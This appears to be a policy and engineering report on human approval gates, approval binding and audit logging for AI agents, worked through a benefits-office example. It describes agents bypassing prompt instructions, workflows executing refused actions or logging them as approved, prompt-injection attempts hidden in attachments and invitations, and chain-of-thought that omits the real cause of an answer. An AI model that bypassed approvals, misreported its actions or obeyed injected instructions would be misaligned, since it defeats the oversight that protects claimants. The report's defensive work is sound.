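Reviewing every step is expensive and still leaves a good deal unchecked. Each case gets ten minutes of review, but this is split into 30 seconds for each of 20 steps, possibly among several officers. Thirty seconds is enough to see that the agent opened the right file, but hardly enough to compare a payslip with the earnings register. Nobody is required to judge whether the 20 steps add up to a fair decision.

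If officers approve only the 200 payment changes, they never see the other 800 cases. Most of those are probably routine, but they include any case where the agent wrongly concluded that nothing should change. If a claimant should have received more because their rent had risen, but the agent proposed no change, the case will not appear in the approval queue. Disclosures of data can miss approval in the same way.

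Requiring approval only for the 40 reductions also leaves out 160 changes that raise a payment or alter it without reducing it. Mistakes in these changes can still harm claimants. Someone who is overpaid may spend the money in good faith and be asked to repay it a year later, and an increase may be smaller than it should have been. But the 40 people with the most to lose each get 12 minutes of an officer's time, which is enough to read the claimant's message as well as the agent's summary.

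The office should probably review all 40 reductions and put the increases under a standing rule that sends unusual ones to an officer. If 20 increases exceed the rule's limits and each takes six minutes to review, that adds two hours, bringing the total workload to about 1.7 officers. The office should employ at least two anyway to cover leave and busy days. Two officers can review 60 reductions in a day, 50% more than usual.

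### The dispute among US officials

US officials disagree about keeping a person in the loop. At a Washington conference on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff and contract support. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* also reports his conditions for letting agents run without a person, which included minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and prior analysis of the networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026).

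Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, had raised the same doubts as Rojas in May. One of his agencies, which regulates trucking companies, handles about 500,000 inspections a year and suspects that they miss many fraudulent carriers. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, Saini argues that for such uses the human must "get out of the loop" or remain the limiting factor. His examples are modest, though, with agents starting requests for documents and taking over what he calls benign decisions. Officials from the Department of Energy and the Medicare agency said at the same conference that they would never remove people from the loop.

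Some of this disagreement disappears once the speakers name a specific action. Saini could leave document requests to a standing rule and still have an official decide whether to take a carrier off the road. Even a document request may need review if missing the deadline carries a penalty. Of Rojas's two safeguards, restricted privileges can prevent some harm, but continuous monitoring usually comes too late to stop a wrong action.

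A staff shortage is a stronger argument against reviewing every step than against reviewing selected decisions. An agency that carries out 500,000 inspections over 250 working days averages 2,000 a day. If each produced one decision that took six minutes to review, the agency would need about 33 officers. That is a real expense, and it would grow if agents found more suspect carriers, but it does not make human review impractical. None of these officials published a workload calculation. Kevin Walsh of GAO raised a different concern at the October event, that the government lacks the oversight and the ability to understand what the technology is doing. If he is right, hiring more approvers will not help much unless they know enough to recognise what they should refuse.

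### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's framework assumes that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow, and concentrates human attention at checkpoints. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry. The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May, with an update on 5 June. It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of point:

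- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- Irreversible actions, which for IMDA include deleting data permanently, making payments and sending communications.
- Unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its scope.
- Points that users choose for themselves, for example purchases above a certain amount.

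The checkpoint for unusual behaviour catches cases that sorting actions in advance would miss. An increase of £38 a week fits the benefits office's standing rule, but an officer should look at it if it is the claimant's fourth increase this month. The item on irreversible actions, taken literally, would require approval for each of the hundreds of routine letters the office's agent sends. A letter confirming a new address can go out under a standing rule, but a letter announcing a cut should wait for the officer who decides on the cut.

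IMDA also advises that the request sent to the approver should be short, explain the risk and avoid long logs. For some decisions the approver should be able to edit the proposal, and for high-risk ones the organisation can require a written reason. A one-minute note on each of the 40 reductions would take the benefits office 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of one officer's working day. The officer also needs access to the claimant's message and the payslip, in case the request leaves something out.

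The framework's public-sector case is GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two AI coding assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and in April 2026 it added Claude Code. In the first phase, GovTech limited the assistants to low-risk systems and barred them from connecting to external tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved tools. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies and later to contractors.

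Developers had found the constant approval requests tiring. GovTech let them run the assistants in sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can run some commands without asking because it can do little damage outside. The benefits office can do the same by letting its agent test calculations on a temporary copy of the claim, so that an officer only has to approve the final change. GovTech's example is weaker support for removing approvals from decisions about people, because it includes no figures for the approvals saved or the errors missed, and because a developer can usually fix bad code before it affects a citizen.

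### When one approver is not enough

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces from a camera against a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

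The two people check the identification. The organisation has to assign someone the further decision of whether to stop or question the person. The word "separately" should rule out a quick countersignature, but two checkers who look at the same blurred image and match score may well make the same mistake.

The two-person requirement has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. A public body that relies on the exception could still require two checks when there is time, such as before officers visit someone's home.

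Article 14(5) does not require two approvers for a benefit cut. If the office wanted two, its 40 reductions a day would take 16 hours of officer time, or the work of about 2.7 officers. It might reserve the second approver for decisions to stop an award, when the claimant could lose all her income.

### Writing a standing rule

Standing rules save most of the staff time, so they deserve as much care as the approvals they replace. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines what 15 agent systems ask their users to approve. Most ask about each command or call, but some also offer a grant for the whole session or an "always allow" button. Such a grant is in effect a standing rule without written conditions, which the user makes to stop the prompts.

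Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, set out what a rule should declare before it replaces human review: the group of cases it covers, what the automatic checks test, which failures they do not test, and how to reverse the result. For increases, the office's rule might read:

- It covers increases of up to £40 a week for claimants with no other change in the past month.
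- The gateway checks that the payslip and the earnings register agree to within £5, and that the day's increases under the rule total no more than £2,000 a week.
- Nothing checks whether the payslip is genuine.
- An officer can restore the old amount before the next payment run.

The line about the payslip is the most useful because it shows the head of benefits what risk she is accepting and gives the monitoring unit something to sample. The rule should name the official who authorised it and expire on a fixed date. At Terminal 3, a company described in IMDA's framework, the human resources director issues a fresh authorisation to a payroll agent before each monthly run, with a limit on the total transfer.

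A long run of approvals is weak evidence that a rule is safe. If officers have approved 500 increases in a row, the agent may be reliable, or automation bias may have led the officers to stop reading. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore do not authorise a rule on past agreement alone. When they replayed records of translation work, their method traced the extra disagreement with human decisions to a single rule that skipped review.

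### Binding an approval to one action

Suppose the agent proposes to cut an award from £120 to £95 a week. An officer checks the payslip and approves the cut. Before the change reaches the payment system, another lookup returns a different wage, and the agent submits a cut to £85 instead. If the office has stored only "reduction approved" beside the claim number, the gateway cannot detect that the amount has changed. The claimant loses another £10 a week, or £520 a year, that no official approved.

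To prevent this, the gateway ties the approval to the exact action:

1. It takes the agent's request and fixes the tool, the claim number, the old and new amounts, the start date and the version of the case file. The version number rises whenever anyone adds or changes something in the file. The gateway writes all this in one standard format, so that "£95" and "£95.00" do not count as different amounts.
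2. It computes a fingerprint of that text with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, while a change of one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string.
3. It shows the officer the fixed details. If she approves, it stores the fingerprint with her name, an expiry time and a random number that makes this approval unique.
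4. When the agent submits the action, the gateway computes the fingerprint again from the request it has just received. A request for £85 gives a different string, so the gateway refuses it and records the refusal.
5. The gateway also refuses if the approval has expired, if the agent has already used it, or if the case file has a newer version.
6. If everything matches, the gateway marks the approval as used and makes the change.

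Even if £85 is the correct amount, it needs a new approval because the officer has never seen the evidence for it. The file version guards against the opposite problem, where the agent still asks for £95 but the claimant has since uploaded a letter saying her job has ended.

The agent must not hold the password to the payment system, or it could make the change directly and skip all six steps. Bindschaedler and colleagues call keeping credentials out of the agent's reach credential confinement. They say that coding tools often fail to do this, because the agent can usually reach the credentials of the person who runs it. Telling the agent in its prompt to wait for approval is not enough, because IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or forget such instructions. The Australian Government's addendum recommends that agencies build safeguards into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass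 approvals.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a stricter form. The approver signs the fingerprint with a cryptographic key that only she holds, so whoever runs the approval software cannot forge her decision. Whoever started the action may not approve it, and the system that executes the action checks the signature. The proposal is a company's draft and has no status as a standard. Schrock acknowledges that a valid signature shows that someone used the officer's registered key, but not that she understood the case or that the cut was lawful.

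In Schrock's example, the request expires after 15 minutes. That would be too short for the benefits office, since a 12-minute review would leave three minutes for queueing and execution. The office could count the time from the officer's decision and let the approval last until the end of the day, because the file version check already detects new evidence.

If an approval can be used only once, the system needs a rule for what happens when the action fails. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what agents may do, the software uses up the permit just before it calls the tool, and the permit stays used even if the tool fails. This prevents one approval from producing two payments, but if the connection drops, an officer has to return to a case she has already decided. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead let the gateway retry with a reference number derived from the approval. The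 payment system can then ignore duplicates, if it was built to recognise the number. Many older government systems may not have this feature, and *Agenra*'s stricter rule is safer for those that don't.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another way to keep the amount from changing. The software saves the complete request when it asks for approval and later executes the saved copy. The agent never submits the action a second time, so the £85 could not have replaced the approved amount. A saved copy can go out of date, though, so the gateway still has to check the file version before it acts.

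Most of the evidence for binding concerns whether it can work. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance, and could reproduce the stored fingerprints where the data included them. They did not compare their design with an approval system in use. Binding also does not protect a claimant whose award should have stayed at £120, because the gateway will carry out a wrong decision exactly as approved.

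### Tests of whether decisions control the work

An approval system can fail by letting a refused action through or by never carrying out an approved one. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for both failures in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They gave three models retail tasks, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, and ran each of 100 cases twice per model, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They then checked the outcome in the shop's database instead of relying on the agent's report. No separate software blocked refused actions, so the result depended on the model.

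The agent carried out no refused action in the 300 refusal cases, but it left the approved task unfinished in seven of the 300 approval cases. In one, it cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. Another was not plainly a mistake, because the agent had found a price difference and asked for confirmation, as a careful clerk might. An agent that did nothing would also have a perfect record on refusals, so a supplier who reports only blocked actions gives little evidence that its agent handles approvals correctly.

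The researchers then ran 3,300 more episodes with approvals only, 1,100 for each model, and varied the wording of the approval in some of them. Agents left 68 episodes (about 2%) unfinished. The researchers also tested frameworks (the software that runs the agent's loop and pauses it for approval) and public workflows built with the automation tool n8n.

| Model or framework | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
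| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1,100 runs with an approval | 44 unfinished (4.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,100 runs with an approval | 6 unfinished (0.5%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,100 runs with an approval | 18 unfinished (1.6%) |
| CrewAI | 672 approved actions after a pause | 336 never carried out (50%) |
| Google ADK | Two approvals sent in one combined reply | One of the two lost in all three tasks, with each model |
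| Agno | Approved transfer whose condition no longer held | Carried out in all four cases, with each model |
| Agno | Approved transfer that the user then withdrew | Carried out in all four cases, with each model |
| n8n | 59 workflows after a refusal | 4 carried out the refused action (7%) |

The losses in the frameworks were much larger than in the models. CrewAI stored the approval after a pause but did not put the approved step back in the queue. When Deng and colleagues fixed the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 actions went through. The Agno failures show why the gateway needs the file version. In one test, an approved transfer was valid only while a reserve remained in the account. The software made the transfer even though another payment had used up the reserve.

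Three of the four faulty n8n workflows requested a decision from a person and then continued regardless of the answer. One published a social media post that the person had rejected. The fourth followed the correct branch after a refusal but recorded the status as "Approved". An inspector who checked only that each workflow had an approval step would have passed all four.

In one comparison, each model attempted 30 tasks five times, for a total of 150 runs. GPT-6.1-Sol finished 142 runs without a restatement of the exact approved action and all 150 with one, but the gain came from only three tasks, too few to rule out chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 left six of its 150 runs unfinished with the same restatement. Deng and colleagues do not claim that the restatement is a general fix.

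Their percentages are a poor guide to how often approvals fail in real offices. The researchers chose cases likely to cause trouble, repeated many of them, and used test copies of shops and banks. The framework faults were in particular versions, and developers may have fixed them since. Even with the perfect record on refusals, the upper limit of the estimated failure rate is 3.7% for each model. If the benefits office refused two reductions a day, or 500 a year, about 18 wrong cuts would go through each year at that rate, unless the gateway stopped them.

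An office can use the method without relying on the rates. Before it buys a system, it can approve and refuse the same reduction on a test copy and check the payment record each time. It should repeat the test with a pause, with two approvals at once and with a new document added after the approval. Once the agent is live, the evening comparison of approvals with payment changes should run both ways, so that staff also find increases that an officer approved but the agent never made.

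### Batches, silence and emergencies

Approvers with long queues will ask to decide several cases together. This is reasonable if the cases share one reason, such as a yearly rise in rates, and the officer can check the rule and a sample. The fingerprint should cover the full list so the agent cannot add a claimant after the decision. The officer also needs to be able to remove one case and approve the rest. The software must track each case separately, or it may lose some, as Google's framework did.

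Reductions are poorly suited to batch approval. An officer who approves 40 in 20 minutes spends 30 seconds on each, no more than under the plan to review every action. The office would have an approval on file for each reduction, but nobody would have examined the claimant's circumstances.

A system can also approve an action by default if nobody answers in time. This fails when requests surge. On the morning when the register listed some wages twice, the agent proposed 60 reductions. Two officers who each take 12 minutes per case can decide ten cases an hour. With default approval after two hours, they would have decided 20 cases, and the other 40 reductions would have gone through unread unless the monitors had suspended them.

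IMDA recommends refusing by default when approvers are unreachable. If the decision is a cut, the claimant keeps £120 while she waits, and the office overpays by £25 a week if the reduction was right. Refusing by default is worse for a claimant who is waiting for an increase. The office should handle those cases with a standing rule or a second approver who receives the case after, say, four hours, so that an official remains responsible for the decision. Other work can continue during the wait, as in *Agent-First Tool API*, where the agent carries on with other tasks and receives a message when the decision arrives.

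In an emergency, stopping the agent should be easy. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output and to halt it in a safe state. The benefits office will seldom need to release an action without the usual approval. If the approval software fails on the day before payments go out, the office can keep paying existing awards and postpone any cuts. If a claimant has no money for food, an officer can enter an emergency payment herself, under her own name.

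Some offices will still want an override for the agent. They could limit it to actions in the claimant's favour, give it to a named senior official outside the monitoring unit, and have it expire within hours. The official should record the reason for using it, and on the next working day someone else should review every action taken under it.

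## Deciding what the audit trail records

Suppose an officer approves cutting an award from £120 to £95 a week, and the gateway makes exactly that change. If the claimant appeals four months later, the office can show only what it stored on the day. It therefore has to choose in advance which fields its event records will contain, and the best guide is what people will later need to find out.

### What an appeal, a fault investigation and an audit need

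A tribunal wants to understand one decision. Engineers investigating a fault start from one bad case and want to find all the others. An auditor checks many cases against the rules, including those where the agent tried something and failed.

| Question | Who asks it | What the office has to store |
|---|---|---|
| What did the claimant report, and when? | Tribunal | The original message and its time |
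| Which facts did the office use? | Tribunal, engineers | The result of each lookup, with the version of the file |
| How did those facts lead to £95? | Tribunal | The rule, its version and the figures that went into it |
| Who had authority to allow the cut? | Tribunal, auditor | The approver, her delegated authority and the approval reference |
| Which agent acted, and with what settings? | Engineers | The agent's identity and the versions of its model, instructions and tools |
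| Which other cases have the same fault? | Engineers | The same version and source identifiers on every record |
| What did the agent try to do without permission? | Engineers, auditor | Refusals, with the reason for each |
| Did the approved change happen? | Auditor | The payment system's own record of it |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly derives its minimum fields from eight questions that someone should be able to answer afterwards. Its record also covers what later happened to the result, such as whether the agent wrote it to memory. The benefits office needs this if its agent keeps notes between runs, because an officer who corrects a wrong wage in the claim file may leave the old figure in the agent's notes.

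The office can use the table to decide which fields to add and which to remove. If nobody can name a question that a field helps to answer, that field probably adds only cost and personal data.

One trail can serve all these readers, but they should not all see the same parts of it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that auditors receive details such as policy versions, the scope of credentials and any overrides. An affected person should see only the action that involves her, the basis claimed for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

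### The minimum in NIST's controls

Three controls in NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems cover what logs contain. AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log and explain why they are enough for a later investigation. AU-12 requires the systems to be able to produce those records. AU-3 sets out the fields in each record. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces them as six items: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved.

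A single line could satisfy AU-3 for the cut to the claimant's payment: "11:19:42, payment system, change to record 4471, from gateway address, account benefits-agent, success." NIST's accompanying guidance, reprinted in Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records*, lists user or process identifiers as suitable for recording identity. The account name would therefore be enough, even if five agents share the account. The line omits the old and new amounts, and a tribunal could not use it to find the wage, the rule or the officer.

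These six items work reasonably well when a named official logs in and conventional software carries out what she entered, because she can explain what the record leaves out. They are too few for an agent that chooses its own steps. However, AU-2 lets the organisation choose the event types, so the benefits office can define approvals, refusals and changes of settings as events and specify extra fields for each.

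Offices covered by the EU AI Act also have to work out their own list of fields. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and some agents in essential public services may fall into that category. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability but leaves the architecture open.

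### What agents add

The first addition is the original request and the chain of delegation from it. In the benefits office, the claimant sent the message, the head of benefits authorised the agent to handle such messages, and the agent may have passed the wage lookup to a second agent. The record of each link should show who passed on what authority, and with what limits. Surapani and colleagues describe an "attribution gap", in which a call carries a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The survey may not be representative, but the gap also exists in standard products. According to the review, every call in Amazon's Bedrock Agents can be traced to the role under which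 the agent runs but not to the human sponsor, so the office has to add that person to the record itself.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes adding two more fields to the chain, one for whether a request went beyond the authority of whoever delegated it and one for where the instruction came from. Suppose a claimant's attachment contains a hidden instruction to open her neighbour's file. The first field would mark the request as outside the agent's authority, and the second would show that the instruction came from a retrieved document. Together they would direct an investigator to the attachment instead of to the official who started the run.

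The record also has to identify the agent and its exact configuration. An office may ask its supplier for one model and get a reply from another, for example when the supplier redirects traffic or replaces a version. The session log in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model used. The office should also store the version of its standing instructions, since changing one sentence can affect every case.

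For each action, the record needs to include the tool's arguments and its result. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the material the model actually received, rather than everything the agent could have looked up. If the claim file holds 60 documents and the agent opened four, a list of all 60 would wrongly suggest that it had considered the other 56.

The record of an approval needs more than the approver's name. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' audit trails, stores the approver's identity, the time and the prompt shown to her. If the agent's summary left out that the claimant's job ends at Christmas, the stored prompt will show that the officer was not told. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) records the identity under which a change runs and the identity of the person who approved it in separate fields, so software can check that the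 two differ.

Refused requests are easy to leave out of an audit trail because they change nothing. *OpenPort Protocol* gives denied requests their own status, separate from failures, and a fixed reason code, so a monitor can count, without reading free text, how often the agent asked for files outside its permissions. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise her week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send her salary details to an outside address. Their design refuses both the salary lookup and the email, and records the rule that applied and the untrusted source of the request. The calendar, salary and mail systems themselves would have no trace of this serious attempt at theft.

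### One benefits case, record by record

The claimant writes that she earns £130 a week and attaches a payslip. Under the office's earnings rule, which is invented for this example, an award falls by 50p for every £1 of weekly pre-tax pay above £100. The table shows the records that matter most for her case. The agent's other lookups and calculations produce records of the same form. Every record also includes the case number, 4471, and an identifier for the run.

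| Event | Time | Written by | What it records | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Claims portal | Message 318 arrives: new job, £130 a week, payslip attached | |
| 2 | 10:02:12 | Agent software | Run starts, with the agent's identity, model and version 14 of its instructions | 1 |
| 3 | 10:02:15 | Gateway | Agent asks to read claim file 4471. Allowed, as the file matches the case | 2 |
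| 4 | 10:02:15 | Claim system | Returns version 31 of the file, including the payslip for £150 before tax | 3 |
| 5 | 10:02:21 | Gateway | Agent asks the earnings register for the wage. Allowed | 2 |
| 6 | 10:02:22 | Earnings register | Returns £150 a week before tax | 5 |
| 7 | 10:02:58 | Gateway | Agent proposes a cut from £120 to £95 under version 9 of the earnings rule. Held for approval | 4, 6 |
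| 8 | 11:19:40 | Approval software | Officer approves, with her name, her authority and the page she saw | 7 |
| 9 | 11:19:42 | Gateway | Finds that the approval matches the action, and sends the change | 8 |
| 10 | 11:19:42 | Payment system | Changes £120 to £95 as transaction P-882 | 9 |
| 11 | 11:19:43 | Gateway | Receives confirmation of P-882 | 9, 10 |
| 12 | 11:19:50 | Gateway | Agent asks to send a letter with the new amount, the reasons and the route of appeal. Allowed under the same approval | 8, 11 |
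| 13 | 11:20:05 | Mail system | Accepts letter L-560 for delivery | 12 |

At the appeal, the claimant insists that she earns £130. The office looks up her letter, L-560, and follows the links back to the payment change, the approval, the proposal and the two sources for the wage. Both sources give £150, which is her pay before tax, while £130 is what reaches her bank account. Her pay before tax is £50 above the limit, so the office cut her payment by half that amount, £25. If the rule counted take-home pay, the cut would have been £15. The tribunal can now focus on the legal question of whether the office applied the right definition of pay.

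The links also help staff detect missing steps. If the trail contains event 10 without event 9, someone or something changed the payment without going through the gateway. If it contains event 9 without event 10, the change may have failed on the way. Timestamps alone are less reliable than links, because if the payment system's clock ran three seconds slow, the system would appear to have cut the award before the gateway requested it.

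### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Engineers commonly link records like these in a trace, which covers everything that follows from one starting point, such as the agent's run. All records in a trace share a trace identifier. Each operation in the trace with a beginning and an end is a span. A span has its own identifier and usually that of the parent span that started it. In the benefits case, events 9 and 11 mark the beginning and end of one span. The payment system's work between them can be a child span if the gateway passes the identifiers with its request.

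The resulting tree shows which operation started which, but the evidence for a decision may lie elsewhere in the tree. The file lookup, the register lookup and the proposal would all be children of the same run, so the tree alone would not show that the proposal relied on both lookups. The office needs to record explicit links from the proposal to each lookup. It also needs to record the case number, because an appeal in four months' time will start a new trace that must be connected to this one.

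OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names and formats for such data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. OpenTelemetry's message format gives a tool call and the tool's response the same identifier so software can match them. Shared names let an office search the records of agents from two suppliers with one query.

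An office that adopts the conventions should check that its product stores the chat history and the system instructions, because both fields are opt-in and a product can follow the conventions without storing either. The provider field is filled in from the information available to the recording software, and OpenTelemetry warns that it may differ from the actual provider. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample of one in ten may be enough to find slow software, but it would leave the office without traces for about nine in ten of the cases that claimants appeal. The office also has to add its own fields for legal authority, the benefit rule and the approval.

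The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a vendor's history of them, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. A search for the old name would miss newer records. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*), and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers there. On 21 August the conventions still had the status "Development" and no official release. The office can use them now if it stores the version with each record and keeps a list of renamed fields. It should itself define the fields that a tribunal will need, so that a software update cannot rename them.

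### Provenance and the W3C model

The explicit links to evidence have a standard form too. PROV-DM, which the web standards body W3C has recommended since 2013, describes how a thing came to exist. It has three basic kinds of item: entities, such as a payslip or a letter; activities, such as a recalculation; and agents, a word that here includes people and organisations as well as software. Named relations connect them. In the claimant's case:

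- The recalculation used the payslip and the register entry.
- The recalculation generated the new award.
- The letter derives from the new award.
- The AI agent carried out the recalculation and acted on behalf of the office.

Surapani and colleagues observe that applying the last relation repeatedly reproduces the chain of delegation. The office can therefore record authority and evidence in one structure.

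The model is most useful after a fault. On the morning when the earnings register listed some wages twice, engineers could start from the faulty entries and follow the relations forward to every award and letter that depended on them. Without these links, they would have to recheck all 200 of that day's payment changes and would still miss any case where the duplicated wage led the agent to propose no change. The drawback is that a run with dozens of calls and large document searches produces a large graph that is slow to query, so the review suggests full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. PROV-DM also does not protect records from tampering or match records from different organisations.

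### Who should write the records

If the agent writes its own log, which is the simplest arrangement, any error in the agent can also be an error in the log. If it misreads the payment system's reply as a success, it will record a payment that never happened. An outsider who has taken control of the agent can make it leave out the actions that matter. Even ordinary workflow software can record the wrong outcome. In the tests, one workflow recorded a refused request as "Approved".

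An agent's own records are useful if the office checks them against another source. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a design in which the agent writes an account of its investigation while three separate programs record its tool traffic, its commands and its changes to files. After the session, another program compares the account with those recordings and calculates how faithful it was. The agent has no part in the scoring. A low score would be a good reason to examine a run, though a high one would not show that the agent had made the right decision.

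The gateway and the target system should write the main records of actions, since each has information the other lacks. The gateway receives the agent's request and the approval, and only it can record a refusal. The payment system can record what changed, including changes that bypassed the gateway, but it may receive only an account name and an amount. Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off when they compare several places to put an enforcement point. In the calendar example, a check at the mail service covers every email but cannot detect that an invitation prompted a particular one. A check in the software that directs the agent can detect this, but it misses calls that take another route.

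The gateway also does not normally receive the model's version or the text sent to the model. The software that runs the agent's loop has to record these, unless the office also routes calls to the model through the gateway. The loop software's records deserve somewhat less trust if the same administrators can change both the agent and its logging.

Each writer should make one record before an action and one after it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) gives programmers a pattern for this, with a third kind of record for errors and a link to the request that triggered the action. *Agentic process evidence* links the two records of a tool call with a shared identifier. If the gateway wrote only afterwards and crashed while the payment system was working, the award would have changed and the gateway would have no record of its request. A record made beforehand would leave an unfinished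 action for someone to check. Tracing software is weak here because it commonly sends a span only after the operation ends.

A public body that buys an agent can't do all this by itself. The agent's developer has to build logging for inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them. The body that deploys the agent then configures the logs for its own work, protects them and sets the alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer is best placed to keep their records consistent. No setting will recover a field that the developer never exposed, so the public body should put its list of fields in the contract and test one complete case before it pays.

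### How much detail to keep

An event record with the fields in the table might be 4 KB, about two pages of text. The context, which is all the text the model receives at each step, is much larger. The figures below are based on one record per action and 250 working days a year.

| Level of detail | Size per action | Per day | Per year | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, account, tool and outcome | 0.5 KB | 10 MB | 2.5 GB | Showing that an account changed a payment |
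| Full event record | 4 KB | 80 MB | 20 GB | Tracing a decision to its facts, rule and approver |
| Full event record and context | 54 KB | 1.1 GB | 270 GB | Studying what led the model to its output |

Recording each action separately before and after it happens would double the second figure to at most 160 MB a day. Even the largest total would fit on an ordinary laptop, so storage is not a good reason to record less. An office with a thousand times as many cases would need about 270 TB a year and would have to take the cost more seriously.

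Much of the context is repetition, because each step sends the model everything from the steps before. Suppose the text starts at 12 KB and grows by 4 KB at each step. By the twentieth step it is 88 KB, and the average over the run is 50 KB. The office can store each new piece only once, which takes 88 MB a day for all 1,000 cases instead of 1 GB. It can also store a fingerprint of the full text at each step, to check later that it has put the pieces back together correctly. Many agents shorten or summarise earlier text when it gets too long, so rebuilding the text works only if the software records anything it removed.

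Surapani and colleagues say an effective log should capture the purpose of the call, the authority for it, the tool's inputs and outputs, the state of the delegation chain, the policy decision and the provenance links. They consider the provenance links to take the most resources to record and query at scale. They also warn that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers, as it may hold the full task, retrieved personal data and details of credentials. More detailed records can also be harder to use. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry dropped its separate event for every message because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and connect.

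The benefits office could keep full event records for everything and the context only for the 200 cases a day that change a payment. That context would take 200 MB if repeated material were not removed. But this would discard the context of cases where the agent wrongly proposed no change. If the office stores each piece of context only once, leaving cases out saves so little space that it may as well keep the context for all of them, within the limits of data protection law.

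### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write out a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. The Australian Government addendum requires agencies to explain how agentic systems reach decisions, and suggests capturing the chain of thought as one way to do this, if necessary by telling the model to "think step-by-step". It says explanations should not expose personal or sensitive data, and that agencies can use a separate, auditable explanation where the chain of thought might do so.

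The reasoning a model writes may not match what drove its output. In experiments since 2023, including some in 2025 on models trained to reason before they answer, researchers have put a hint in a question, such as a note pointing to one of the answers. Models often switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, though how often this happened varied a good deal between models and types of hint. When a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing out its steps, the steps tend to be more informative about how it reached its answer, but a benefits case may be easy enough that the model hardly needs them. Nobody can tell from a single transcript whether its reasoning is complete.

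Designers of audit trails disagree about whether to store the model's chain of thought. *Agentic process evidence* includes it in the session log. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. These practical objections would apply even if the chain of thought were accurate.

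The office does not need the agent's chain of thought for the claimant's appeal. The officer made the decision to cut the award, so her reasons are the ones that count, and anyone can check the £25 using the wage and the rule. For an increase under a standing rule, the reasons are the facts and the conditions in that rule. If the office presented the chain of thought to a tribunal as its reasons, it would rely on a text that may leave out the real cause.

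Some choices don't follow a formula. For example, the agent might read an ambiguous letter from an employer as confirmation that a job is permanent. For these choices, the office can require the agent to record in a fixed field which document and passage it relied on, and have the gateway confirm that the agent opened that document during the run. The entry is still the agent's own claim, but an officer can compare the passage with the conclusion in a minute.

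Engineers can run a stronger test if the office has kept the context. They can run the same model on the stored text 20 times, then 20 more times with the employer's letter removed. If the agent calls the job permanent equally often without the letter, the letter probably had little influence, even if the agent cited it in its chain of thought. The test requires the exact model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then. Storing the seed, a number that controls randomness in the model's output, helps only somewhat, because reusing it only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry.

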